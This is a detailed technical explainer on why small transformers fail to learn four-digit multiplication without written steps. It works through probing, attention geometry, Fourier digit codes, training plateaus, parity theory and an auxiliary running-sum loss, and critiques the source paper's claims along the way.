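For example, take c_4 in 8331 × 5015. The column sums s_3 = 48 and s_2 = 18 give an estimate of 48 + 18/10 = 49.8 for ĉ_3. The model has already written c_3 as 9, so the candidates for ĉ_3 are 39, 49, 59 and so on, and 49 is the closest. The carry is therefore 4, the running sum in column 4 is 23 + 4 = 27, and the answer digit is 7. Columns 0 and 1 are never needed for this digit, because leaving them out puts the estimate of ĉ_3 off by at most 1.7. So the network needs only 10 of the 13 partial products that contribute to c_4, as long as the digits it has already written are correct.

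The written digits could make rounding unnecessary. In column 3 of the example, subtracting them as 0.965 from the weighted sum of 49.965 leaves exactly 49. Since subtraction is linear, attention heads could in principle do it while adding up the products, and a probe could then read ĉ_3 exactly before the MLP runs.

This is what a network could do with the information available to it. Extending the swap test from operand digits to answer digits could show whether this network does it. If the 9 written for c_3 in the example were replaced with a 2, a network that uses the written digit to correct a rough estimate would take ĉ_3 to be 52, the closest number to 49.8 that ends in 2. It would then carry 5 and predict 8 for c_4. A network that computes the carry from the products alone would still predict 7.

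If the written digits supply this information, the long-range dependency is somewhat milder than the paper's account implies. Predicting c_4 would still require all eight operand digits, but not every product from the lower columns or the exact running sum from the column below. The hard part would be gathering the right digit pairs for the current column and adding their products accurately.

### Whether the network uses what the probe finds

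Information can be readable from a hidden state without influencing the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could accurately read the count from the hidden states at the objects' positions, but changing those states did not affect the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly at the same positions, even though the states there did affect the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split hidden states into separate features. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the model's output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

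Researchers usually establish that a network uses a value by intervening on it. They may delete part of a hidden state or switch off a head (ablation), or copy a hidden state from one run into another to see whether the answer changes (activation patching). Bai, Pres and colleagues report neither for the internal states of the successful network. Their swap test changes only the input, so it shows that the operand digits matter but not which stored pairs or which representation of ĉ_k the effect passes through.

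Patching in the whole hidden state from another problem after the second-layer heads have finished would not show whether the network represents ĉ_k. Only the MLP at the same position comes between that state and the prediction, so the patch would transfer the other problem's answer either way. For this reason, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), who patched carries in a later six-layer multiplication model in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, treat patches after its last layer only as a sanity check.

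A more informative experiment would shift the hidden state only along the direction that the probe found, far enough to raise the probe's output by 1. If the MLP uses the running sum encoded in that direction, the predicted digit should also go up by 1, with 9 turning into 0. A researcher could test the attention tree one layer earlier by replacing the first-layer state at b_2 with one from a problem in which a_1·b_1 is 7 instead of 3 and a_0·b_2 is still 0. If the second layer gets its products from that state, ĉ_2 should rise from 19 to 23 and the network should write a 3 for c_2. If c_2 stays at 9, the network is not using the pair of products stored at b_2 in the way the tree suggests.

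Even without such tests, the pieces of evidence partly support one another. The attention maps show a plausible route for the digits that matter in the swap test, and the probe recovers roughly the quantity that should appear at the end of that route. It would be odd for a network this small to build all of this and then get every product right by some unrelated means. But the evidence doesn't show that the network follows the column procedure in detail, and it is weakest on the carry.

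### Intermediate values in other models that reason silently

Researchers have also looked for intermediate steps in language models that answer without writing out their reasoning. *LLMs do not think step by step in implicit reasoning* (2024) probed models for the intermediate steps of problems they solved this way and found hardly any trace of them.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, obtained a more mixed result, and they tested it with interventions. They studied a three-layer transformer trained with CODI, a method in which a model learns from written steps but then answers after producing six internal vectors in place of text. The task was a chain of simple calculations. Each step multiplies the previous result by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50:

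s_t = (s_(t−1) · x_t + 1) mod 50, starting from s_1 = x_1

With inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate value s_2 is 5 and the answer s_3 is 21.

In this two-step version, the model computed s_2, and probes could read it at all six internal vectors with a confidence close to 1. Liang and Pan then gave the model a wrong x_2 and copied in hidden states from a run with the right one. Copying a state at the marker before the first internal vector restored the correct answer in every case. The same repair worked about 80% of the time at the first vector and about 70% at the second, in the earlier layers. It never worked at later vectors, although s_2 was just as readable there. The model therefore used s_2, but probing couldn't show at which positions changing it would affect the answer.

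Their other interventions show that patching results also need careful interpretation. When they blocked the answer position from attending to the internal vectors and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%. Restoring access to any one of the first four vectors recovered most of the accuracy, even for the third and fourth, where patching had no effect. Perhaps correcting the value at one late vector isn't enough because the answer position still reads the wrong value from the earlier ones. The multiplication network stores the product a_0·b_1 in at least two places, so a failed patch at one of them would need the same caution.

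With three steps, the model still formed both intermediate values. With four or more steps, up to the longest chains of 31, probes could reliably find only the last one or two values. Adding up to 20 internal vectors did not produce a longer chain, and neither did using more layers or heads. With a prime modulus such as 41, accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate value disappeared.

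Liang and Pan attribute the difference between moduli to how much information each step loses. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 gives the same result for 3 as for 8, so the earlier value can't be recovered from the result. About 60% of possible multipliers lose information in this way, so the last few inputs often determine most of the answer. Modulo a prime, every step with a nonzero multiplier is reversible, so the answer depends on the whole chain. They found the same difference in a second task, where they could directly set how many steps lose information.

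Carrying in multiplication is closer to the forgetful kind. Ten values of ĉ_(k−1) produce the same carry, so each column discards most of the detail from the one below. This comparison goes beyond what Liang and Pan tested. Multiplication is also harder than their task in one way, because a column can bring in up to four new products, while each step of their chain brings in one input. If the comparison holds, it would help explain how a network with only two layers can get every carry right.

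The multiplication network also holds its intermediate values differently from the two-step CODI model, where s_2 forms first and then feeds into the answer. Bai, Pres and colleagues' probes show a running sum for each column from 2 to 6. Each sum forms in the last layer, at its own position, where no later column can read it, so the sums don't form a longer version of the CODI chain. The network instead passes later columns the pairs of digits in its first layer and the answer digits already written.

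## How the successful model represents digits and pairs of digits

Bai, Pres and colleagues also studied how the successful network represents single digits and the digit pairs that its first layer collects. They treated each hidden state as a point in a high-dimensional space and plotted the points using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the points vary most. In these plots, the outputs for digit pairs form clusters of clusters, and the ten single digits sit at the corners of a prism.

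### A pair of digits as a weighted sum

Suppose a first-layer head gives a share α of its attention to the operand digit a_i and the rest to b_j. The head first multiplies the vector of each digit by the same learned matrices. Call the results A_i and B_j. Apart from a small remainder, the head then outputs

α·A_i + (1 − α)·B_j

The head's possible outputs lie in a Minkowski sum, which is the set formed by adding each point in one set to each point in another. In a small example with three digits and two dimensions, the matrices map 1 to (0, 0), 2 to (10, 0) and 3 to (0, 10), and a_i receives 80% of the attention.

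| | b_j = 1 | b_j = 2 | b_j = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a_i = 1 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| a_i = 2 | (8, 0) | (10, 0) | (8, 2) |
| a_i = 3 | (0, 8) | (2, 8) | (0, 10) |

Each row forms a small triangle, and the three small triangles sit at the corners of a triangle four times as large. The digit with more attention determines which small triangle a pair falls in, and the other digit determines its place within that triangle. Bai, Pres and colleagues found this nesting in plots of actual head outputs, with the same shape at both scales. If the head split its attention equally, (1, 2) and (2, 1) would both give (5, 0). This wouldn't be a problem here, because the order of the digits doesn't affect their product.

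Their explanation for the matching shapes uses covariance matrices, which describe how far a set of points spreads in each direction:

Σ_output = α²·Σ_A + (1 − α)²·Σ_B

This equation assumes that the two digits are independent, as they are in randomly drawn problems, and that α is the same in every problem. It also leaves out the remainder. Bai, Pres and colleagues ignore position information, which makes A and B the same set of ten points. Σ_A and Σ_B are then equal, so the whole cloud spreads in the same directions as a single set of digits. Fixing a_i leaves only (1 − α)²·Σ_B, a smaller version of the same spread, so PCA shows the same shape for one cluster as for the whole cloud. In a real network the match is only approximate. A position vector that only shifted every point would not change the shape, but GPT-style networks usually also rescale each hidden state before attention, which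 can distort it.

Little of this structure is specific to multiplication. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (2023) proves that the combined output of several attention heads always lies in a Minkowski sum of one set of points per head, and *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) derives the same result. A single head produces the nested pattern whenever it splits its attention between two digits in steady proportions, even in a network that multiplies badly. So the nesting comes from the architecture, but the successful network had to learn which digits to pair.

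### Why the sum is not yet a product

According to the paper's abstract, the network "implements partial products in attention heads" by forming Minkowski sums. This claim is stronger than the equation supports, because a weighted sum identifies the two digits without multiplying them.

In the example, the points for (1, 1) and (2, 2) add up to (10, 0), and so do the points for (1, 2) and (2, 1). A linear function of the head's output must therefore give the same total for both sets of pairs, but the products total 1 + 4 = 5 for the first set and 2 + 2 = 4 for the second. The two sums of outputs are equal for any choice of A and B, so however the network encodes digits, a linear function of this output can't approximate a·b better than 4.5a + 4.5b − 20.25, the formula behind the probe benchmark of about 12.

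A nonlinear step has to form the product. An MLP could do this with squares:

a·b = ((a + b)² − a² − b²) / 2

For 8 and 5, this gives (169 − 64 − 25) / 2 = 40. Each unit of an MLP applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs, so a head output that mixes both digits is a convenient input for computing their product. The attention weights could also contribute if α changes with the digits, a possibility that the equation for the head's output leaves out. Bai, Pres and colleagues do not identify where the model multiplies the digits, so the first-layer MLP is only the most likely place.

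### Ten digits on two pentagons

For single digits, Bai, Pres and colleagues use a Fourier basis, a set of waves that each repeat a whole number of times (the frequency k) over the ten digits. They chose frequencies 0, 1, 2 and 5, which give six functions of a digit n.

| Frequency k | Functions | Repeats every |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (constant) |
| 1 | cos(36°·n), sin(36°·n) | 10 digits |
| 2 | cos(72°·n), sin(72°·n) | 5 digits |
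| 5 | (−1)^n | 2 digits |

The parity function (−1)^n is 1 for even digits and −1 for odd ones. Frequencies 0 and 5 have no sine function because it would be zero for every digit.

At the position where the successful network predicts c_2, the final hidden states form a pentagonal prism. The direction in which these states vary most separates even digits from odd ones, placing them on two parallel pentagons. The next two directions follow the frequency-2 pair, cos(72°·n) and sin(72°·n), which determines the corner where each digit n sits.

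| Angle | Even pentagon | Odd pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 5 |
| 72° | 6 | 1 |
| 144° | 2 | 7 |
| 216° | 8 | 3 |
| 288° | 4 | 9 |

Digits at matching corners differ by 5. These three coordinates distinguish all ten digits, because a number's parity and its remainder after division by 5 together determine its last digit.

A code like this suits the final step of each column, where the network has to reduce the running sum ĉ_k to its last digit. Adding 10 to a number leaves its parity unchanged and takes it exactly twice around the pentagon, so numbers with the same last digit have the same position. In column 3 of 8331 × 5015, the running sum is 49, which is odd. Its angle is 49 · 72° = 3,528°, or nine full turns plus 288°. The odd digit at 288° is 9, the correct c_3.

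The network still has to convert the running sum into the angle. Attention heads can't do this by adding up codes for the partial products, because adding two points on a circle doesn't add their angles. The last MLP probably does the conversion, since probes recover ĉ_k as an ordinary quantity just before it and the prism appears just after it, but Bai, Pres and colleagues did not test this.

The prism also omits the tens digit, so 9 and 49 share a corner. This doesn't matter in the final layer, where the network needs only the answer digit, but it would be a problem earlier. If a first-layer head attended equally to two digits represented only as points on the prism, its output would be the same for 1 and 2 as for 6 and 7. The products, 2 and 42, have the same last digit but contribute differently to the carry. A network that collects digits for multiplication therefore needs some information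 about their size, such as the frequency-1 functions, which would distinguish these two pairs.

### How much the fit statistics show

Bai, Pres and colleagues measured how well the six functions describe the network by fitting them to patterns of ten numbers, one for each digit. Some patterns came directly from the dimensions of the digit embeddings, the vectors with which the network first represents each digit. The others came from taking dot products of the ten embeddings with the last MLP's output weights and with the final hidden states. They report the median R², the share of the variation across the ten numbers that the fit accounts for.

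Six functions can fit ten numbers fairly well even when no code is present. One function is constant, and the other five span five of the nine remaining dimensions, so a random pattern has an average R² of 5/9. The next table compares the reported medians with this baseline and with some other simple patterns whose R² can be calculated directly.

| Pattern over the ten digits | R² with six functions |
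|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.56 on average |
| 1 for one digit and 0 for all others | 0.56 |
| The value of each digit, from 0 to 9 | 0.84 |
| Scores that fall with the squared distance from one digit | 0.85 to 0.97, median 0.87 |
| Digit embeddings | median 0.84 |
| Output weights of the last MLP | median 0.95 |
| Final hidden states | median 0.99 |

The embeddings score well above chance, but this doesn't show whether their code is periodic or simply increases with the digit, because the digits' own values, which form a straight line with no repetition, score just as high. The final hidden states are stronger evidence of a periodic code. A pattern that only singled out the answer digit would score 0.56, and one based on closeness in value would typically score 0.87.

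Even there, 5/9 may be too low a baseline. Dot products with the embeddings carry over any pattern in the embeddings, so a random hidden state could also score well above 5/9. Projecting random vectors onto the same embeddings would give a fairer baseline. The paper doesn't include one or report these fits for the failing network.

Bai, Pres and colleagues also report an R² of 1 in all three places after adding frequencies 3 and 4. This result is guaranteed, because the larger basis contains 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 10 independent functions, which can fit any ten numbers exactly. The paper's appendix incorrectly describes this basis as eight-dimensional.

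### Earlier periodic codes for numbers

Researchers had already found periodic codes in networks that add. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113, so its results start again from 0 after 112. The network represents each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies w and combines them using identities such as

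cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

This turns addition into rotation around a circle. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five main frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a related code in three language models trained on general text (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B). When these models add numbers up to 99, their hidden states represent each number with a linear component and waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, which the paper calls a generalized helix. To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, they ran the model with a wrong first number and patched in a helix fitted to the right one. This raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real hidden state and 6.13 for a PCA approximation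 of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. They could not isolate how the model combines the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. When the task was multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than PCA (5.16 against 6.65).

Periods of 10, 5 and 2 correspond to frequencies 1, 2 and 5 over the ten digits. Bai, Pres and colleagues took these frequencies from Kantamneni and Tegmark rather than from a search through all frequencies. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) also examined multiplication questions and found strong components with periods near 2.5 and 3.3. These correspond to frequencies 4 and 3, the two that the six functions leave out.

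Ordinary Fourier functions are also a more natural code for addition than for multiplication. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 113. With the numbers in their usual order, the model's vectors for 1 to 112 were spread across all Fourier frequencies. But each of these numbers is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. When Nguyen ordered the numbers by exponent, only four frequencies stood out. Four-digit multiplication involves both multiplying and adding, so it makes sense that the clearest Fourier pattern appears at the end, after the addition.

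### Whether the network needs the prism

A Fourier pattern can be present without being useful. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. The LSTM's number embeddings had the stronger signal at period 10, yet a linear classifier could predict a number's last digit from them no better than chance. Similar periodic peaks appeared even in how often each number occurs in the text. The prism plot is better evidence than a frequency spectrum because it shows the ten digits at separate corners, but it doesn't establish that the network needs this arrangement to multiply.

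The main comparison is with the failing network, whose final hidden states show no obvious pattern at the same position. But that position predicts c_2, which the failing network eventually learns, so a two-layer network can get this digit right without a prism, unless the pattern exists but isn't visible in the three-dimensional plot. Comparing the middle digits wouldn't show whether a prism is necessary either, because the failing network gets them wrong and a disorderly plot would be unsurprising.

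Satariyan and colleagues studied a six-layer model that gets 89% of four-digit products right. Its digit embeddings lie on a circle in order of value, so a multiplication network doesn't need to embed digits as a prism at the input. The model's later layers could still represent them as one.

Ablation would be a more direct test, but the paper doesn't include it. Removing one frequency at a time from an earlier layer would be more informative than removing all six functions from the final hidden states, which would erase nearly everything that distinguishes one digit from another there. Another test would be to repeat the ICoT training with random digit embeddings that stay fixed. If the network still reached 100% accuracy, that would show it doesn't need Fourier-coded digits as input, though it could still build a prism in its later layers.

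## Why standard training stalls on the middle digits

Without written steps, the two-layer network learns some answer digits almost immediately and others not at all. Bai, Pres and colleagues recorded each answer digit's loss during standard training and the norm (overall size) of the gradient it produces. The losses for c_0 and c_1, the two lowest digits, soon fall to near zero, closely followed by the loss for c_7, the highest. The network learns c_2 later, but the losses for c_3 to c_6 level off and stay there.

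The gradient norms follow the same order. Once the network predicts a digit confidently and correctly, that digit's loss contributes little gradient, so before long only the middle digits still produce a sizable one. Their gradients keep updating the weights, but the predictions don't improve. The 12-layer network also stalls on the middle digits.

### How wrong the middle digits are

Bai, Pres and colleagues give no accuracy for individual digits, only a "digit-level accuracy" of about 81%, which they don't define. If it covers the eight answer digits, and the four learned ones are always right, then c_3 to c_6 average 62%:

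(8 · 0.81 − 4) / 4 = 0.62

An average accuracy of 62% on these four digits is surprisingly high if the network never learned them, since guessing would give about 10%. It is also hard to reconcile with an exact-match accuracy of 1%. If each digit were right 62% of the time and errors were independent, 15% of products would be correct. Even the most uneven split, with two digits always right, one right 38% of the time and one at chance, would give about 4%.

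The numbers are more consistent if the 81% also counts the separator symbols before the answer, which are the same in every problem. With seven separators included, average accuracy on the middle digits falls to 29%, and independent errors would leave 0.7% of products correct. An average product would then have almost three wrong digits instead of one or two. This is only a guess about how the researchers calculated the figure, and a breakdown by position would show whether the guess is right.

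### A failure to learn, in a network that could multiply

Standard training must be failing to find weights that compute the product, because such weights exist. The ICoT network has the same layers, heads and inputs as the failing network, and it gets every test product right. Copying its weights into the failing network would make that network equally accurate.

The failing network has exactly the same architecture as the successful one, which appears to use it to store and retrieve digit pairs. The failing network lacks the weights to do this. A University of Chicago article about the study is therefore wrong to say that the model is trapped "without an architecture that lets it store and retrieve intermediate information". If the architecture were at fault, no change to the training text or the loss could help.

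The article also claims that the model stays stuck however long it trains or however large it gets. But the experiment covers only two model sizes and 60 epochs, and the 2-billion-parameter MathGLM reached 94.9% accuracy with far more training data.

A similar gap between what a network could compute and what it learns appears in other tasks. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to multiply long sequences of elements from a group, a set with its own multiplication table. For one group of 60 elements, A_4 × Z_5, a transformer of some fixed depth can in principle always find the final product without writing out steps. Their four-layer networks found it only 25% of the time on sequences of 128 elements. The networks narrowed the answer down to the correct set of four elements but did no better than chance within it. The evidence for such a gap is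 stronger in four-digit multiplication, because ICoT produced working weights for the same network that fails under standard training. The group result guarantees a solution only at some fixed depth, which may be more than four layers.

### Counting dependencies doesn't predict the order

Bai, Pres and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies. The network learns c_7 almost at once, even though all 16 partial products contribute to it, so the number of digits that affect an answer digit does not determine how hard it is to learn. The next table compares the number of possible combinations of those digits for each answer digit with the 80,800 training problems.

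| Answer digit | Operand digits it depends on | Possible combinations | Training examples per combination | Under standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_0 | 2 | 100 | 808 | learned early |
| c_1 | 4 | 10,000 | 8 | learned early |
| c_2 | 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.08 | learned later |
| c_3 to c_6 | 8 | 81 million | 0.001 | never learned |
| c_7 | 8 | 81 million | 0.001 | learned early |

The network could learn c_0 and c_1 as lookup tables. The training set contains almost all of the 10,000 digit combinations that determine c_1, each appearing eight times per epoch on average. A lookup table can't work for c_2, because the training set contains at most 8% of the combinations. To predict c_2 on new problems, the network must have found a rule that extends to combinations outside the training set, so it can learn some of the arithmetic without help.

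A lookup table is even less plausible for c_7, but that digit is easier to predict another way because it depends mostly on the size of the two factors. In 8331 × 5015, the leading digits 83 and 50 put the product between 8300 × 5000 = 41,500,000 and 8400 × 5100 = 42,840,000, so c_7 has to be 4. When such bounds fall on either side of a multiple of 10 million, the digit already written for c_6 determines which of the two possible values is correct.

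Satariyan and colleagues explain their own model's early success on c_7 differently. They say c_7 depends on a single pair of digits if carries are ignored. But column 7 has no partial product of its own, as they note elsewhere, so without carries there would be nothing to predict. Size is a better explanation, and their results support it. Their network writes the leading digit, c_7, before any other answer digit is available, yet in the version with spaces between digits, c_7 is still among the first digits it learns.

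Size is less useful for c_6. The bounds in the example leave both 1 and 2 as candidates, and the network hasn't written c_7 yet. An estimate from the two leading digits of each factor would get c_6 right in roughly 80% of problems. So a network could predict this digit far better than chance without learning to compute it, which might explain part of the digit-level accuracy. The same estimate soon becomes useless for the digits below c_6.

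The network learns c_2 but not c_6, even though computing c_6 exactly looks no harder. Given the answer digit just before each, c_6 needs six partial products (those in columns 4 to 6) and c_2 needs five. The training text always contains the correct earlier digit, even when the network predicted it wrongly.

A possible reason is that the carry into c_2 depends on the column sum s_1, which the network has already learned in order to predict c_1. No digit that the network learns early requires the exact column sums s_4 and s_5, so it has to learn both before c_6 improves much beyond a size estimate. This would also explain why the network learns inward from both ends of the answer and gets stuck in the middle.

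*Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this from simpler arithmetic. Six-layer transformers trained to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit also learned the digits from both ends inward. In a second task, adding four numbers of up to three digits, the transformers learned the highest digit of the sum first and the units last, even when they had to write the units first.

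To explain the order in addition, they used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The hundreds digit of an input number gives some information about the thousands digit of the sum. No single input digit gives any information about the lower digits of the sum, because the other three numbers can shift the result to any digit with equal probability. But once the carry into the next higher column is known, the input digits in a column give information about its answer digit. The networks learned the digits in the order this information became available.

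Zhao and colleagues then replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The networks failed to learn the lower digits, and error rates on those digits stayed near 90%, the rate expected from random guessing. The same happened when the answers were correct but the thousands digit was left out of the loss. Learning one digit can therefore depend on having learned another. Their multiplication task has only one product per column, so it doesn't reproduce the middle columns of four-digit multiplication, where several products are added. But it shows that networks other than the two-layer one also learn from both ends.

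### Local optimum or long plateau

According to the abstract of *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, standard training "converges to a local optimum", but the body of the paper more cautiously describes the flat losses as suggesting one. A local optimum is a setting of the weights that no small change improves. A plateau is a region where improvement is possible, but the loss falls so slowly, or in a direction so hard to detect, that training makes no visible progress. More time, more data or a different random seed may get a network off a plateau, whereas escaping a local optimum requires a sufficiently large change to the weights.

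Neither the flat loss curves nor the gradient norms can distinguish a local optimum from a plateau. At a local optimum, the gradient averages to zero over the whole training set, but the gradient from a single batch usually isn't zero because each batch pulls the weights in a slightly different direction. The middle digits can therefore keep producing sizable gradients in either case. The appendix states that these digits never receive "the right gradients" in the 12-layer network, but the norms can't confirm this because they measure a gradient's size, not its direction.

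A direct test for a local optimum would compute the gradient at the stalled weights over all 80,800 problems and, if it is close to zero, measure the curvature of the loss. Any direction in which the loss curves downward would rule out a local optimum. Bai, Pres and colleagues report neither measurement, nor any results from other seeds or amounts of data. Their claim therefore rests on one training set and on networks of two sizes reaching nearly the same accuracy. That agreement makes bad luck with a single seed less likely, but it doesn't distinguish a local optimum from a plateau.

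Satariyan and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit problems, 12 times as many as in the 2025 experiment. They trained it for 200,000 steps with 128 problems each, or 25.6 million problems including repeats, compared with 4.8 million over 60 epochs in the 2025 experiment. Without spaces between the digits, this network also got only 1% right and never learned the middle positions. This suggests that 12 times the data isn't enough by itself, although it was a single run and the network had to write the leading digit first, which makes the task harder. However, some networks trained without intermediate steps, such as GPT-2 Medium and MathGLM, do get the middle digits right in most problems.

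### Why gradients give so little guidance

The theory of why such plateaus occur is clearest for parity, the task of telling whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Suppose an input has 25 bits and the network must learn which 12 of them count toward the answer. If it has identified only 11 of the 12, the answer is still equally likely to be odd or even. The network therefore predicts no better than if it had identified none, so partial progress does not lower the loss.

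The same problem shows up in the gradient. Let y be the correct answer (0 or 1), p the probability that the network assigns to 1, and f the score from which it computes p. For a weight w, the gradient of the next-token loss is

∂loss/∂w = average of (p − y) · ∂f/∂w

Early in training, p is close to 1/2 for every input, so the gradient measures how strongly ∂f/∂w, the effect of the weight on the score, is correlated with the answer. This correlation is exactly zero unless that effect depends on all 12 relevant bits, and even then it is usually tiny. There are 5,200,300 ways to choose 12 bits out of 25, and the parities of any two different choices are uncorrelated. The squared correlations of any one function with all these parities therefore add up to at most 1. The average squared correlation is at most 1 in 5.2 million, which corresponds to a correlation of about 1 in 2,280.

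Random variation between examples hides a signal this weak unless the gradient averages over millions of examples. Each additional bit roughly doubles the number of possible choices, so the number of examples needed grows exponentially. The loss is nearly flat around the weights, so this theory predicts a plateau and gives no reason to expect a local optimum, a dip that the weights would have to climb out of.

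Intermediate targets remove the difficulty. If the relevant bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the running parities are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Each depends only on the previous one and a single new bit. A network trained to predict them can learn which bits matter one at a time, and each bit it learns lowers the loss. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves this benefit for parities in which half of the d input bits count. With intermediate labels, a simple sequence model reaches any desired accuracy in a number of gradient updates polynomial in d. Without them, its error rate almost always stays close to 50% unless the number of updates is exponential in d.

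Like Huang and colleagues, *Learning through Internalization* proves that this benefit can remain after the written steps are removed. A simplified one-layer transformer first learns to write the running parities. As training removes these steps one by one, the transformer learns to give the final parity directly, in time polynomial in the number of input bits. But the MLP in this proof is fixed to tell odd from even, so the network only has to learn which bits to attend to. The multiplication network has to learn both where to attend and how to do the arithmetic.

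The same paper describes an experiment with the 12-of-25 parity in which a tenth of the training labels are flipped. A two-layer network with no attention receives all 25 bits at once. Training on the bits alone fails. If the network also receives the partial parities at first, and these are then blanked out in stages, it learns to compute the parity without them. No bit is farther away than any other in this network, so distance can't be what makes the task hard. Distance may not be the main difficulty in multiplication either, despite the name "long-range dependency". The middle digits might be just as hard to learn if all the operand digits were next to each other, because the network would still have to combine them all before its predictions improved.

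He and colleagues tested intermediate targets on parity in four-layer transformers. With only the final answer as a target, the networks reached 66% accuracy on 8-bit strings and 50% on longer ones. In 18 other runs, the networks had to predict the running parity at every position, still without writing anything down. Fifteen of these runs reached at least 99.7% and three stayed at 50%, so success depended on the random seed, as it did in the nine-digit ICoT runs. In a related task, predicting whether a long sequence of permutations combines into an even or odd one, accuracy stayed near chance after 120,000 steps of training on the final answer alone.

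### How far the theory applies to multiplication

None of these proofs covers multiplication, but it contains a parity problem. A product of two digits is odd only if both digits are odd, so a column sum is odd when an odd number of its pairs consist of two odd digits. The answer digit is odd when that sum plus the incoming carry is odd.

A single digit provides some information about whether a column's sum is even or odd, unlike a single bit in a true parity problem. If every digit is equally likely to be odd or even, a column with n products has an even sum with probability 1/2 + (1/2)^(n+1). Knowing that a particular digit is even raises this to 1/2 + (1/2)^n, and knowing that it is odd lowers it to exactly 1/2.

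| Products in the column | Chance that the sum is even | If one digit is known to be even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 75% |
| 3 | 56.3% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 53.1% | 56.3% |

A single input digit can determine whether c_0 is odd or even, because c_0 has one product and no carry. In column 3, which has four products, a single digit barely changes the odds, and the incoming carry weakens the signal further. Leading digits can't be 0, which changes the figures for column 3 slightly. Past the middle, column 6 has only one product again, but its carry depends on all the columns below it. So the signal is weakest for roughly the digits that the network fails to learn, though unlike in parity, it never disappears entirely.

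The difficulty in multiplication also differs from that in the parity theorems, where the network has to find which bits count among many possible choices. In multiplication, the relevant digits are in the same places in every problem, and the network has to learn how to pair them and add their products. The theorems also describe how the amount of training needed grows with input length, so they don't show whether 80,800 examples or 50 million would be enough at a fixed length of four digits.

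*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) extends the argument beyond parity. It introduces the globality degree, which is roughly the smallest number of input tokens that, combined with how often each token occurs, reveal something useful about the answer. Transformers trained from scratch have trouble learning targets with a high degree, even when some setting of their weights would solve the task. Written steps help when they split the target into parts that each have a low degree. This matches the contrast between the two multiplication networks. But single digits already reveal a little about the middle digits of a product, so it isn't clear that the middle digits have a high globality degree. Someone would have to work out the degree before using it to explain the failure.

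In *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) study a model that learns to fit a linear relationship to data by imitating successive steps of gradient descent. They calculate how many example steps the model needs before it can continue correctly beyond the steps it saw in training. If the model has little data for each problem, more example steps can at first make its longer calculations worse. The analysis includes neither multiplication nor a comparison with training on answers alone, so it doesn't explain why the middle digits stall.

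The theory's most applicable claim is that progress on an intermediate result must lower the loss. Training the network to predict the running sum ĉ_3 would meet this requirement. A larger digit anywhere in column 3 tends to raise the sum, so a network that took account of even one more digit would predict it more accurately. But the training text contains only the sum's last digit, and knowing any single operand digit barely helps predict it.

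## The auxiliary loss that teaches the running sum

Bai, Pres and colleagues trained their two-layer network to predict the running sum, ĉ_k, as well as the answer. They kept the standard training text, which contains only the problem and the answer, and added an auxiliary loss, an extra term that measures how accurately the second layer predicts ĉ_k in each column. With this loss, the network got 99% of four-digit products right, compared with 1% for a network of the same design under standard training.

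### Two readouts and eight targets

The method attaches a readout to two of the four attention heads in the second layer. A readout is a learned vector w_h. At the position from which the network predicts c_k, the dot product of w_h with the output of head h gives a single number, z_k^h, which should equal the running sum:

z_k^h = w_h · (output of head h when the network predicts c_k)

The auxiliary loss is the squared error, averaged over the eight columns and the two heads. The total loss adds it to the next-token loss with a weight λ:

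L_aux = average of (z_k^h − ĉ_k)² over k = 0 … 7 and both heads

L = L_next-token + λ · L_aux

For 8331 × 5015, some made-up predictions from the two heads would give these errors:

| Column k | Target ĉ_k | First head | Squared error | Second head | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 14 | 4 | 17 | 1 |
| 2 | 19 | 22 | 9 | 18 | 1 |
| 3 | 49 | 45 | 16 | 51 | 4 |
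| 4 | 27 | 30 | 9 | 26 | 1 |
| 5 | 17 | 15 | 4 | 19 | 4 |
| 6 | 41 | 38 | 9 | 41 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The squared errors add up to 53 for the first head and 11 for the second. Dividing each by 8 gives 6.625 and 1.375, and averaging those gives an auxiliary loss of 4. If the next-token loss were 0.5 and λ were 0.1, the total loss would be 0.9.

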